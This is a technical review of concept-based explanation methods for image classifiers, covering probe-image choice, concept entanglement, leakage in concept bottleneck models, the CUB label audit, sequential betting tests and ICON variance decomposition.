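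The result also depends on which collection supplies the probe images (the example pictures). In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they fitted one vector per collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.1.

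Perpendicular vectors can still produce similar scores. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8 because the activations vary together. The low cosines are more worrying for sensitivities, which depend on the direction itself. One could check how far the scores agree by scoring Pascal's images with the ADE20k vectors.

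Other comparisons by Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the choice of image collection does change explanations. With ADE20k, the concepts that best predicted the output "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". The researchers named 123 units with both collections, and 60 got very different names. One reason may be that some concepts are much more common in one collection. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers advise using probe images similar to the classifier's training images.

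They also found that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each label is, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For bird attributes and bird species, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. Even so, if a bathroom is easier to recognise than a bathtub, a "bathtub" vector can be fairly accurate just by responding to bathrooms. The class "bathroom" will then have a large shift on "bathtub", including for bathrooms that only have a shower.

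### Concepts that nearly always occur together

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues call a concept vector entangled with another concept if images that show the other concept score higher on the vector than images that don't. They created entanglement on purpose, using drawings of coloured and textured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the vectors was slightly positive. When triangles were the only red shapes and all triangles were red, the cosine was almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept.

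Vectors for different colours often had negative cosines with each other. Each shape has only one colour, so red makes blue and green less likely, and a "red" score partly measures the absence of the other colours. A class could therefore have higher "red" scores without containing anything red, because it contains little blue.

Entanglement also affected TCAV scores. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set. That result doesn't quite rule out that the network used colour, since red is a reliable sign of a triangle in this collection and a network could treat it as evidence and still recognise every striped triangle. Showing the network red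 striped squares would have been a better test of whether it used colour.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher ran such a test in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They rendered scenes with two to four of six 3D shapes and controlled how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They trained networks to detect all six shapes, then tested them on scenes where the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus hardly depended on the correlation in training, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data.

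At a correlation of 1, the networks were right about whether a torus was present in 99.5% of test scenes, but right about the icosphere in only 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. The "icosphere" score may simply have repeated the "torus" score. If scenes with two, three and four shapes are equally common, and no shape appears twice in a scene, the two shapes are both present or both absent in about 44% of scenes, so a repeated score would be right about that often.

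A correlation between two shapes could also lower accuracy for a third. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for the cylinder dropped to 80.7%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share features that the network no longer needed to learn. Training a separate network for each concept removed most of this side effect. Giving more weight to training scenes with only one of the two correlated shapes also helped, raising accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

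An ordinary test set would have hidden the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues therefore tested real photographs from CUB, the bird dataset on which Koh and colleagues tested their bottleneck models. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on test images with both concepts or neither to accuracy on those with only one. When the two attributes were strongly correlated, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast, accuracy was lower on images with only one of them.

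They also removed the bill from one of the bird photographs, and the network still gave high scores to "black bill", "bill shorter than head" and "all-purpose bill". Two of these scores stayed high even after they removed the whole head. A single photograph is only an illustration, but they found something similar with traffic signs. Erasing the digit 1 from a sign barely changed the score for "number 1", whereas erasing the 2 next to it changed the scores for both digits.

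### Leakage and how to measure it

In these examples, a score goes wrong because concepts occur together in the images. In a concept bottleneck model, the class labels can also distort the scores. Many such models train on both tasks at once and minimise

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the class)

where λ is the weight on concept accuracy. When λ is small, a score that helps to predict the class can lower the total even if it describes its concept badly.

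*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a toy task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the class is 1 if at least one concept is present. In a model that learned the concepts separately from the class, scores for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, as they should be, apart from a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, images with the same true value of the first concept got different scores for it depending on the class and the second concept. With λ = 0.01, the scores resembled the class labels more than the concept.

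If the concepts are independent and each appears in half of the images, the first concept is present in two thirds of the class-1 images and in none of the others. A perfect score then has a class shift of 0.67, all of it in the prevalence part. A score that copies the class label has a shift of 1, all of it in the residual part, as with the earlier "striped" score that detected zebras. Leakage makes the shift larger but less informative about the concept.

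Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and the mutual information I(s; y) is the amount by which knowing s reduces this uncertainty. Write s_i for the score of concept i, c_i for its true value and y for the class. The concept-task leakage of concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(s_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

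and the inter-concept leakage between concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(s_i; s_j) / √(H(s_i)H(s_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

CTL measures how much more information the score gives about the class than the true concept does. ICL measures how much more information two scores give about each other than the two true concepts do. Both are averaged over the concepts. In the toy task, with the same assumptions as before, the class has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the first concept is present removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. Knowing a score that copies the class removes all 0.81 bits, so CTL_1 is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If both scores copied the class, they would be identical even though the concepts are independent, so ICL would be 1.

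Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and every class correctly. They then replaced all the concept scores with the true values. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other, which had a lower λ, fell 67 percentage points short. Rounding the second model's scores to 0 or 1 would have given the right answer for every concept, but its class predictions depended on the exact scores.

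Across eight data sets, including CUB and a collection of skin lesions, models with more leakage tended to lose more accuracy in this replacement test. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL and between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Both measures have limitations. A good "striped" score also reflects how much of the picture the stripes fill, which a yes-or-no label leaves out, and CTL would count this accurate extra detail as leakage. A score that responded to manes instead of stripes could still have a CTL of zero, if it carried exactly as much information about the class as the true concept does.

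#### Four architectures compared

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured leakage in a task where they had set the rule themselves. The images show fictional robots, and the class depends on body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. The list of concepts is incomplete on purpose. It names six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots have other types. The researchers compared an ordinary bottleneck model with three variants:

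- A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The class prediction uses these vectors and not just the score.
- A probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a random vector with a bell-curve distribution.
- An energy-based model (ECBM) learns concepts and classes together, and predicts the class from the image until someone corrects a concept.

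They also rounded the models' concept scores to yes-or-no answers. Rounding doesn't change any of the answers, so any loss of accuracy means that the prediction had used something in the scores other than those answers.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with rounded answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
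| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The leakage values come from a single training run. The last column averages ten runs and covers only the robots whose concepts the test replaced.

Low leakage doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. The ECBM's scores contain almost no extra information about the class, but its class prediction doesn't come from those scores. The ordinary bottleneck's scores do contain some extra information, but rounding them doesn't lower its accuracy, presumably because its class predictor already works with yes-or-no values.

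The unlisted feet are a likely cause of the leakage in the ordinary bottleneck. The detector for a pointed square foot will probably give a higher score to another kind of pointed foot than to a flat one. The true value is "no" in both cases, but pointed feet count towards one of the classes, so the class is easier to predict from the score than from the true value. The class labels can't have caused the leakage, because the bottleneck's concept detectors were trained only on concept labels.

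Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a bottleneck model that gets its concepts from CLIP, on 25 bird species from CUB. The model identified 84.8% of the birds correctly. Its accuracy fell to 44.5% when they replaced all its concept scores with values that matched the human labels. For a model trained on the human labels, the same correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is large and suggests that the CLIP scores helped identify the species largely through information that the concept names don't describe.

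### The audit of the CUB birds

Most work on bottleneck models uses CUB, which has 11,788 photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* begins with the two versions of CUB's concept labels. For the original by-instance labels, one annotator marked the attributes of each photograph. Koh and colleagues turned these into by-class labels by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, including those for the tail when the tail is out of the frame.

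The two versions agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations marked as most certain raises agreement only to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the by-class label marks as absent, for instance because only males of the species have it.

An ordinary bottleneck model in the audit matched the by-class labels on 94.8% of the pairs. A model that predicted only what the annotators saw would match about 82%. The annotators made mistakes, so 82% isn't an exact ceiling, but a much higher figure suggests that the model recognises the species and predicts its typical attributes. The by-class labels also distort any split of a class shift, because they mark each attribute as present in either all or none of a species' photographs.

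#### How much species information the scores contain

The researchers first trained classifiers to name the species from the by-instance labels alone, without any image. The best one was right for 37.5% of the birds. They then did the same with the concept scores of trained models and compared the results with the models' own species predictions:

| Model and labels | Own prediction | From concept scores | From rounded scores |
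|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, by-instance | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, by-instance | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, by-class | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, by-class | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

The difference between the first two columns shows how much of a model's accuracy comes from information that bypasses its scores. With by-instance labels, the difference was 15 percentage points for the CEM. A classifier that used the CEM's internal vectors reached 68.6%, so those vectors contained the information missing from the scores. An ordinary bottleneck predicts only from its scores, so its small differences probably come from how the researchers fitted the new classifier.

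The difference between the last two columns is the species information lost in rounding. It was 13 points for the CEM and 5 for the ordinary bottleneck with by-instance labels, and almost nothing with by-class labels. But rounding doesn't remove all the extra information. With the ordinary bottleneck's yes-or-no answers, 52.1% of the birds could be identified, compared with only 37.5% from the annotators' own answers about the same attributes. Leakage could explain the gap, but so could noise in the annotators' answers, because a network that learns from thousands of photographs may answer more consistently than individual annotators.

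Next, the researchers varied how much of the picture each score could use, training on by-class labels:

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species identified from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, also trained on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

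The first four rows are hard to interpret. Each species has its own combination of by-class labels, so a model that predicted all the labels correctly would also identify every species. Smaller patches lower the concept accuracy, which removes species information whether or not there was any leakage. The last row, which has the same patch size as the second, is clearer evidence that training on the species makes scores match their concepts less closely.

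The audit also found a simpler source of error in the scores, the lengths of the vectors. A projection is the product of the activation vector's length, the concept vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. In a standard bottleneck model, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores and the angle only 0.3%. Images with longer activation vectors had more concept scores at their extremes. A class whose images tend to have long activation vectors could therefore shift on many concepts for a reason unrelated to any of them.

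#### Where on the bird the scores come from

When each score depends on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, researchers can see exactly which patch produced it. With by-class labels, the highest-scoring patch was close to the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. Scores for the body, wings and tail mostly came from the head, which is often the best guide to the species. With by-instance labels, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes, so the labels caused much of the problem. The figures for tail and leg attributes were still only 8% and 4%.

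The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model trained on by-class labels, it fell by 0.44 on average on a scale from −1 to 1, much more than when they blurred a random area. But the drop was 0.76 for head attributes when they blurred the head, and only 0.14 for attributes of other parts when they blurred those parts. In the CEM, blurring the part a concept describes changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by just 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who looked only at the concept scores would see almost no reason for the new prediction.

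### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If scales aren't on the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't recognise reptiles reliably. The missing information has to reach the class prediction in some other way.

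The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that the model's representation of each concept has a part A_i, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder R_i. With C for the true concepts, X for the image and Y for the class, the conditions are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything the image reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts.
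- Localisation: I(Y; A_i | R_i, other representations) ≈ I(Y; C_i | other concepts). The correctable part adds as much information about the class as the true concept does.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the error in predicting the class once every concept is set to its true value. The paper proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if corrections change only the intended part. Localisation is hard to train for directly, but the paper suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

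The main test uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model has 500 extra unnamed units, which can carry any information about the image. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. Its accuracy rose when people supplied correct concept values. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models, but only two did without the extra loss term.

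This refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model makes predictions in the same way as the restricted one. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and those units probably account for most of the 26-point gain. The concept AUCs are also weak evidence because they use the by-class labels. The CUB audit shows that a score can match those labels when it is based on the species, identified from the bird's head.

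The experiment also does not show that a leaky concept score is safe to interpret. The 500 unnamed units in this model can hold most of the extra information, which leaves the 22 concept scores free to measure their concepts. A class shift on one of those scores could then still reflect its concept. In a model without such units, the extra information may end up in the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that some leaky models of this type stop responding usefully to corrections when concepts are missing.

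The robot task gives the argument partial support. Before any corrections, the CEM classified 85.8% of the robots correctly and the ordinary bottleneck 77.6%, so access to extra information made up for much of what the concept list lacked. But this worked poorly for new kinds of feet. The CEM's internal vectors recorded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed or flat, and a classifier trained on robots with such feet could predict this from the vectors with 99% accuracy. The CEM's own class predictor, trained only on familiar feet, made little use of this information.

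## Statistical inference: what score distributions alone can say about causes

Even an accurate grass score can correlate with the zebra logit when the classifier doesn't use grass. In the earlier example, the logit depended on stripes alone, but the grass score rose with it because stripes and grass had a correlation of 0.8. Anyone who can edit the images or the activations can show this directly. An analyst who has only a table of scores and outputs, with one row per image, has to use statistics instead, for example by comparing images with equal "striped" scores and checking whether "grassy" still predicts the logit.

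### Three kinds of independence

Teneggi and Sulam use comparisons like this to define what it means for a concept to matter to a prediction. They set out three null hypotheses, which are claims that a statistical test can reject. Each is a claim of some form of independence, meaning that knowing the concept score doesn't change the probabilities of the output. Here, ŷ is the classifier's output for one class, s_j is the score of concept j, and s_−j is all the other scores on the analyst's list.

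| Test | Null hypothesis | For the concept "stick" and the class "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Global | ŷ is independent of s_j | "Dog" outputs have the same distribution at every "stick" score |
| Global conditional | ŷ is independent of s_j given s_−j | The same holds among images with equal "tail" and "paws" scores |
| Local conditional | For one image, matching s_j as well as the scores in a set S leaves the distribution of ŷ unchanged | Among images that match this one on "tail", also requiring a match on "stick" makes no difference to the "dog" outputs |

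Dogs often appear with sticks in photographs, so the global hypothesis is probably false even if the conditional one is true. The local hypothesis can be true for some photographs and false for others.

In all three tests, the researchers select images or activations with certain scores. They never add a stick to a photograph or change its activations. Rejecting a hypothesis therefore shows at least that the output and the score are statistically linked.

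### Testing by betting

An ordinary test collects all the data first and then computes a p-value. Teneggi and Sulam let an imaginary gambler bet against the null hypothesis, one round at a time. The gambler starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1. In the global test, a round goes as follows:

1. The gambler decides what fraction v of the current wealth to bet.
2. Two new images arrive with their outputs and scores, (ŷ₁, s₁) and (ŷ₂, s₂). Swapping the scores gives two artificial pairs, (ŷ₁, s₂) and (ŷ₂, s₁).
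3. A function ρ, fitted only to earlier images, gives high values to pairs that look real and low values to pairs that look artificial. The payoff is κ = tanh[ρ(ŷ₁, s₁) + ρ(ŷ₂, s₂) − ρ(ŷ₁, s₂) − ρ(ŷ₂, s₁)]. The function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.
4. The wealth changes to K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + vκ).
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the test stops and rejects the hypothesis. With an accepted false-alarm rate of α = 0.05, this threshold is 20.

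If the output and the score are independent, the artificial pairs are as likely as the real ones. The payoff then averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts.

If they are dependent, ρ gradually learns to recognise real pairs and the wealth tends to grow. A gambler who always bets half and gets a payoff of 0.3 each round multiplies the wealth by 1.15 per round and passes 20 after 22 rounds, or 44 images. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by this stopping time, so a concept's rank reflects how easily its link with the output can be detected, not how far the output would move if the concept changed.

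The conditional test needs only one image per round. It compares the image's "stick" score with a random one drawn from the distribution of "stick" scores among images with the same "tail" and "paws" scores. The local test draws two sets of activations. One set matches the image on the scores in S, and the other also matches it on "stick". The bet is that the classifier's outputs for the two sets differ.

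Testing 20 concepts gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so the thresholds must be higher. The first concept must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200, the third 133 and so on. This keeps the expected share of findings that are false at or below 5%.

### Results where the links are known

On artificial data, all three tests kept the false alarm rate within the guaranteed 5% and stopped sooner when the link was stronger. The form of ρ mattered a great deal. In the conditional test, a version based on linear comparisons never detected the link, however strong it was.

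In a second experiment, Teneggi and Sulam placed coloured handwritten digits in a 4 × 4 grid and trained a ResNet18 on 50,000 such images to count each kind. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, and the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros. Blue twos and purple sevens were unrelated to the rest.

The tests recovered this structure from the network's counts. The global test found no link between red threes and blue twos or purple sevens, and the conditional test found none between red threes and blue zeros once the other counts were known. In individual pictures, the number of green fives mattered to the count of red threes only if there were orange threes, as the researchers had designed.

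The network probably doesn't use the green fives to count red threes, though. Someone who saw only the other digits could guess the number of red threes correctly 90% of the time. The network's counts were right more than 99% of the time, so it must have used the red threes themselves. Adding another green five to the picture would probably leave its count of red threes unchanged. The test correctly detected a dependence in the pictures, which the network's counts reproduced because they were accurate. Teneggi and Sulam compare their result with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the pixels behind an output. It highlighted only the red threes. They regard this as a failing because users wouldn't learn of the dependence on green fives, but the heatmap may well describe the network better.

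### Results on photographs

For photographs, the researchers used eight image-text models, including several versions of CLIP. AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species and lists each species' attributes. For each of ten of these species, they tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. They compared their tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), a linear classifier trained to predict the species from the concept scores.

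| Method | F1 for picking the species' own attributes | Agreement between models' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Global test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| PCBM | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The agreement measure runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Each method picked its top ten concepts from a set of 20. Ten of the 20 were correct, so random picks would average an F1 score of 0.50. The conditional test and the PCBM scored barely higher. This may be partly because the measure treats attributes the species lacks as unimportant, whereas a high "striped" score could reasonably count against "polar bear".

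The local test's results look much stronger on the CUB birds, but a classifier that used none of the tested attributes could produce much the same results. For each photograph, the researchers tested seven attributes that the bird had and seven that it lacked, using human labels instead of scores. F1 was 0.93 when they matched images on one other attribute and 0.88 when they matched on four. They had chosen the seven present attributes because these were much more common in that species than among birds in general. Images that match on such an attribute include more birds of the species, so any accurate classifier will give them higher outputs for that species. Matching on the absence of a randomly chosen attribute changes the mix of species far less, because most birds lack most attributes. The high F1 score therefore shows that the test detects differences in prevalence.

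Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, has no concept labels to check against. Agreement between rankings from different models was 0.51 for the global test, 0.54 for the conditional test and 0.45 for the PCBM. The local test added some detail about single images. For example, "fishing" may not matter for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but it did matter for a photograph of one in water.

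### Conditioning on an incomplete list

In the example with stripes and grass, conditioning gives the right answer if both concepts are on the list. Among images with equal stripes, the logit is constant, so it can't vary with grass. If the analyst leaves stripes off the list, the test can't hold them fixed, and with enough images it will wrongly indicate that grass matters.

An inaccurate score for stripes causes partly the same problem. Suppose the listed "striped" score has a correlation of 0.89 with the activation that the logit depends on, and the rest of the score is random noise. Among images with equal "striped" scores, that activation still varies, and grass still helps to predict it. Controlling for the score lowers the correlation between grass and the logit only from 0.8 to 0.51, so grass would still appear important in a conditional test. Many scores were far less accurate than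 this when checked against labelled concepts, so a conditional link is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

Adding concepts can also make the results more misleading. If a list contains both "striped" and "stripy", and their scores are nearly identical, each adds little information once the other is known, so the test may find both unimportant. Adding a concept can also create a false association. Suppose stripe and grass scores are unrelated, and a "savanna" score is their sum. Among images with the same "savanna" score, those with higher grass scores must have lower stripe scores. Conditioning on "savanna" but not on stripes therefore creates an association between grass and a logit that depends only on stripes.

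Teneggi and Sulam mention two further limitations. The conditional and local tests have to estimate which scores or activations are usual given the others, which can be hard. The model also may not represent the concepts a user asks about. The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't account for either problem, or for concepts missing from the list.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) also consider concepts jointly, but they ask how much of a layer's variation each concept accounts for. They object to linear probes (linear classifiers or regressions that predict a concept from a layer's activations) because a probe, like a concept vector, can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies its concept.

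ICON needs images with concept labels. It adds the class label to the list of concepts and then works in two steps:

- Partial least squares, a standard statistical method, looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and searches again, until a new pair would add less than 1%.
- For each pair, ICON explains the sum of activations with the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each further concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.

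Adding up a concept's credits gives its share of the layer's variance. These shares and the unexplained remainder sum to 1, so they can be compared between layers.

The order of entry decides who gets the shared variance. Take an activation that simply equals the amount of stripes, again with a correlation of 0.8 between stripes and grass:

| Concept labels | Enters first | Share for stripes | Share for grass |
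|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Stripes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact | Grass | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Stripes labelled with noise (correlation 0.75 with the activation) | Grass | 0.11 | 0.64 |

With exact labels, stripes have the larger weight and enter first, so ICON correctly gives the first row. In the last row, noisy labels reduce the weight of stripes below that of grass, so ICON gives grass most of the credit. Rane and colleagues describe their rule as a convention, because the data don't determine how to divide variance that two concepts share.

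#### Tests with a known answer

The best evidence for ICON comes from interventions on simulated pictures. The researchers set a concept in the program that drew the pictures and measured how much of a layer's variance it caused. Of the 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the pictures. Across 90 trained networks, ICON assigned a median of 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts in the layer before the logit, compared with 39% for the best of seven other methods. In the layer before that, the figures were 34% and 52%. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

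At the logit, ICON misplaced 15% of the importance and a classical regression measure misplaced 14%, so ICON had no advantage there. Variance is most informative about the decision at the logit, because a hidden layer can contain a great deal that the later layers ignore.

Another test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added the dark rim of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained a network on each version. The networks relied more on the rim when it appeared in more of the melanoma training pictures. For the network trained on the 90% version, removing the rims from the test images lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. The share that ICON assigned to the rim in the output layer, out of all the listed concepts and classes, rose from about 0% to 43%.

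They then audited the network that had never seen a rim in training, using pictures in which rims and melanoma had correlations of up to 0.94. ICON gave the rim a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, but the linear probe gave it up to 12%. The network's early layers registered the rim because it was in the pictures, and the later layers filtered it out. In an early layer, the class shift for melanoma on "microscope rim" would have been large, even though the network had never learned to use the rim.

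#### Brain scans and their validation

There was no known answer against which to check ICON's results for two networks that read brain scans. One network distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, with an accuracy of 60.0%. ICON attributed most of the explained variance in the network's output to sex, and almost none to binge drinking after accounting for sex. Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's finding indirectly, since it shows what a new network can learn without sex as a shortcut rather than what the first network did.

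The other network estimated people's ages. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its estimates to true age, less than 1% to other concepts and about 22% to none of the listed concepts. The probes ranked several more concepts highly, above all employment status. The researchers then assembled groups in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. If the network had used that concept to estimate age, its errors should have grown. For the six concepts they could test this way, the average error changed by at most 0.07 years, and no change was statistically significant. They also tested whether the estimate depended on each of eight concepts, given age and the other seven. It depended on three, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. This agreement is encouraging, but the second check is itself a conditional independence test, so it would probably share any error ICON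 makes because a concept is missing from the list.

The 77% for age is less informative than it seems, because an accurate estimate of age must vary with age whatever features it is based on. The network's accuracy alone (R² = 0.75) implies a figure of about this size.

The same issue would affect the zebra example. If "zebra" is on the list with "striped", and the zebra logit follows the label slightly more closely than it follows stripes, then "zebra" enters first and is credited with the variance they share. "Striped" could then get a small share even if the network recognises zebras by their stripes. Rane and colleagues partly avoided this with the skin lesions by auditing the networks on pictures where the rim and melanoma were only weakly correlated. They call their method observational, recommend checking any concept it flags with targeted tests, and don't settle when its shares can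 be interpreted causally.

### Necessity and sufficiency from co-occurrence

Some researchers use causal words for quantities they calculate from observed images. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) call a concept necessary for a class if the network detects the concept in every image it assigns to the class, and sufficient if the network assigns every image with the concept to the class.

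To measure this, they copy the part of the network that follows a chosen layer and retrain the copy to detect the concept. They then run both versions on a sample of unlabelled images. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, they calculate two proportions:

P = share of images with a class probability above t whose concept probability is above 1 − t

R = share of images with a concept probability below 1 − t whose class probability is below t

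The necessity score is the area under the curve of 2PR/(P + R) as t varies. It is 1 if there are no counterexamples, and 0.5 if the two probabilities are independent and evenly spread.

In the main experiment, a network was trained to tell dogs from cats using pictures of dogs with "dog" written on them and pictures of cats with "cat" written on them. The caption "dog" was estimated to be 98% necessary for the class "dog". For a network trained with random captions, the experiment found no clear relationship between caption and class.

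Whether the 98% shows that the network read the captions depends on the images in the sample, and Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili don't say whether the captions matched the animals in this test. Suppose one network reads only the caption and another looks only at the animal, and neither makes mistakes:

| Sample of images | "Dog" predictions with a "dog" caption, caption reader | "Dog" predictions with a "dog" caption, animal recogniser |
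|---|---|---|
| Captions match the animals | 100% | 100% |
| All four combinations, equally common | 100% | 50% |

When captions match the images, the caption would seem perfectly necessary even if the network didn't use it. Comparing these results with those for random captions doesn't settle whether the network uses the caption if both the network and the sample images changed.

A later experiment in the same paper did use all four combinations. The absence of the caption "cat" was 96% necessary for the class "dog", so the network hardly ever answered "dog" when the caption was "cat", even for pictures of dogs. The causal wording is justified here because the researchers added the captions themselves, independently of the animal. This is close to the interventional effects that Goyal and colleagues measure with CaCE. The sensitivities had the wrong sign in this test, because moving the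 activations towards "cat" raised the output for "dog" on every image.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili acknowledge that the sample matters and say it should resemble the images the network will encounter. This advice can be counterproductive for measuring causes. If nearly all the zebras a network will encounter stand on grass, a representative sample makes grass look necessary.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derive similar measures from three requirements. A concept's importance should be a sum over separate images, it should be proportional to how common each kind of image is, and it should be high when the concept and the prediction agree. With c(x) for the concept and h(x) for the prediction, both running from −1 for "absent" to 1 for "present", two of the resulting measures are

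necessity = E[c(x) | h(x) = 1]

sufficiency = E[h(x) | c(x) ≥ θ]

where θ is a threshold for counting the concept as present. The first is the average value of the concept among the images that the model assigns to the class. It is therefore the class mean from the formula for the class shift, with predicted members of the class in place of true ones. If 95% of the images that a network calls zebras show stripes, the necessity of stripes is 0.9. Legs could well score higher, even if the network never looked at them.

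Feng and colleagues prove that this kind of necessity is close to the average sensitivity in TCAV, which would justify more of the causal wording. But the proof requires activations of length 1 and a very strict classifier. For the two quantities to differ by less than 0.1, every image in the class must have activations within about 3 degrees of the class's weight vector. This is close to the collapsed arrangement Papyan and colleagues describe, where class shifts and sensitivities agree anyway.

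The measures are more useful for comparing two models on the same images. Feng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest that both reached 87% accuracy, and found that the forest was more likely to predict "chair" for images with leather. The images were identical, so the difference must come from the models. But the models could be responding differently to something that accompanies leather, such as the shape of a sofa, rather than to leather itself.

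### Causal direction from the shape of a scatterplot

Statistical dependence is symmetric, so if the output depends on a score, the score also depends on the output, and this dependence alone doesn't show the direction of causation. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) try to recover that direction from finer details of the joint distribution.

Suppose x takes any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and causes y = x + e, where e is random noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The spread of y is then the same for every x, but the spread of x depends on y. When y is 0, x can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5; when y is 1.4, x must lie between 0.9 and 1. If we assume the noise is unrelated to the cause, only x → y fits the data.

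Means and correlations can't reveal this asymmetry, because they treat x and y alike. A class shift consists of means, so it can't reveal the asymmetry either. The asymmetry disappears when the relationship is linear and both quantities are normally distributed, as in the model of stripes and grass.

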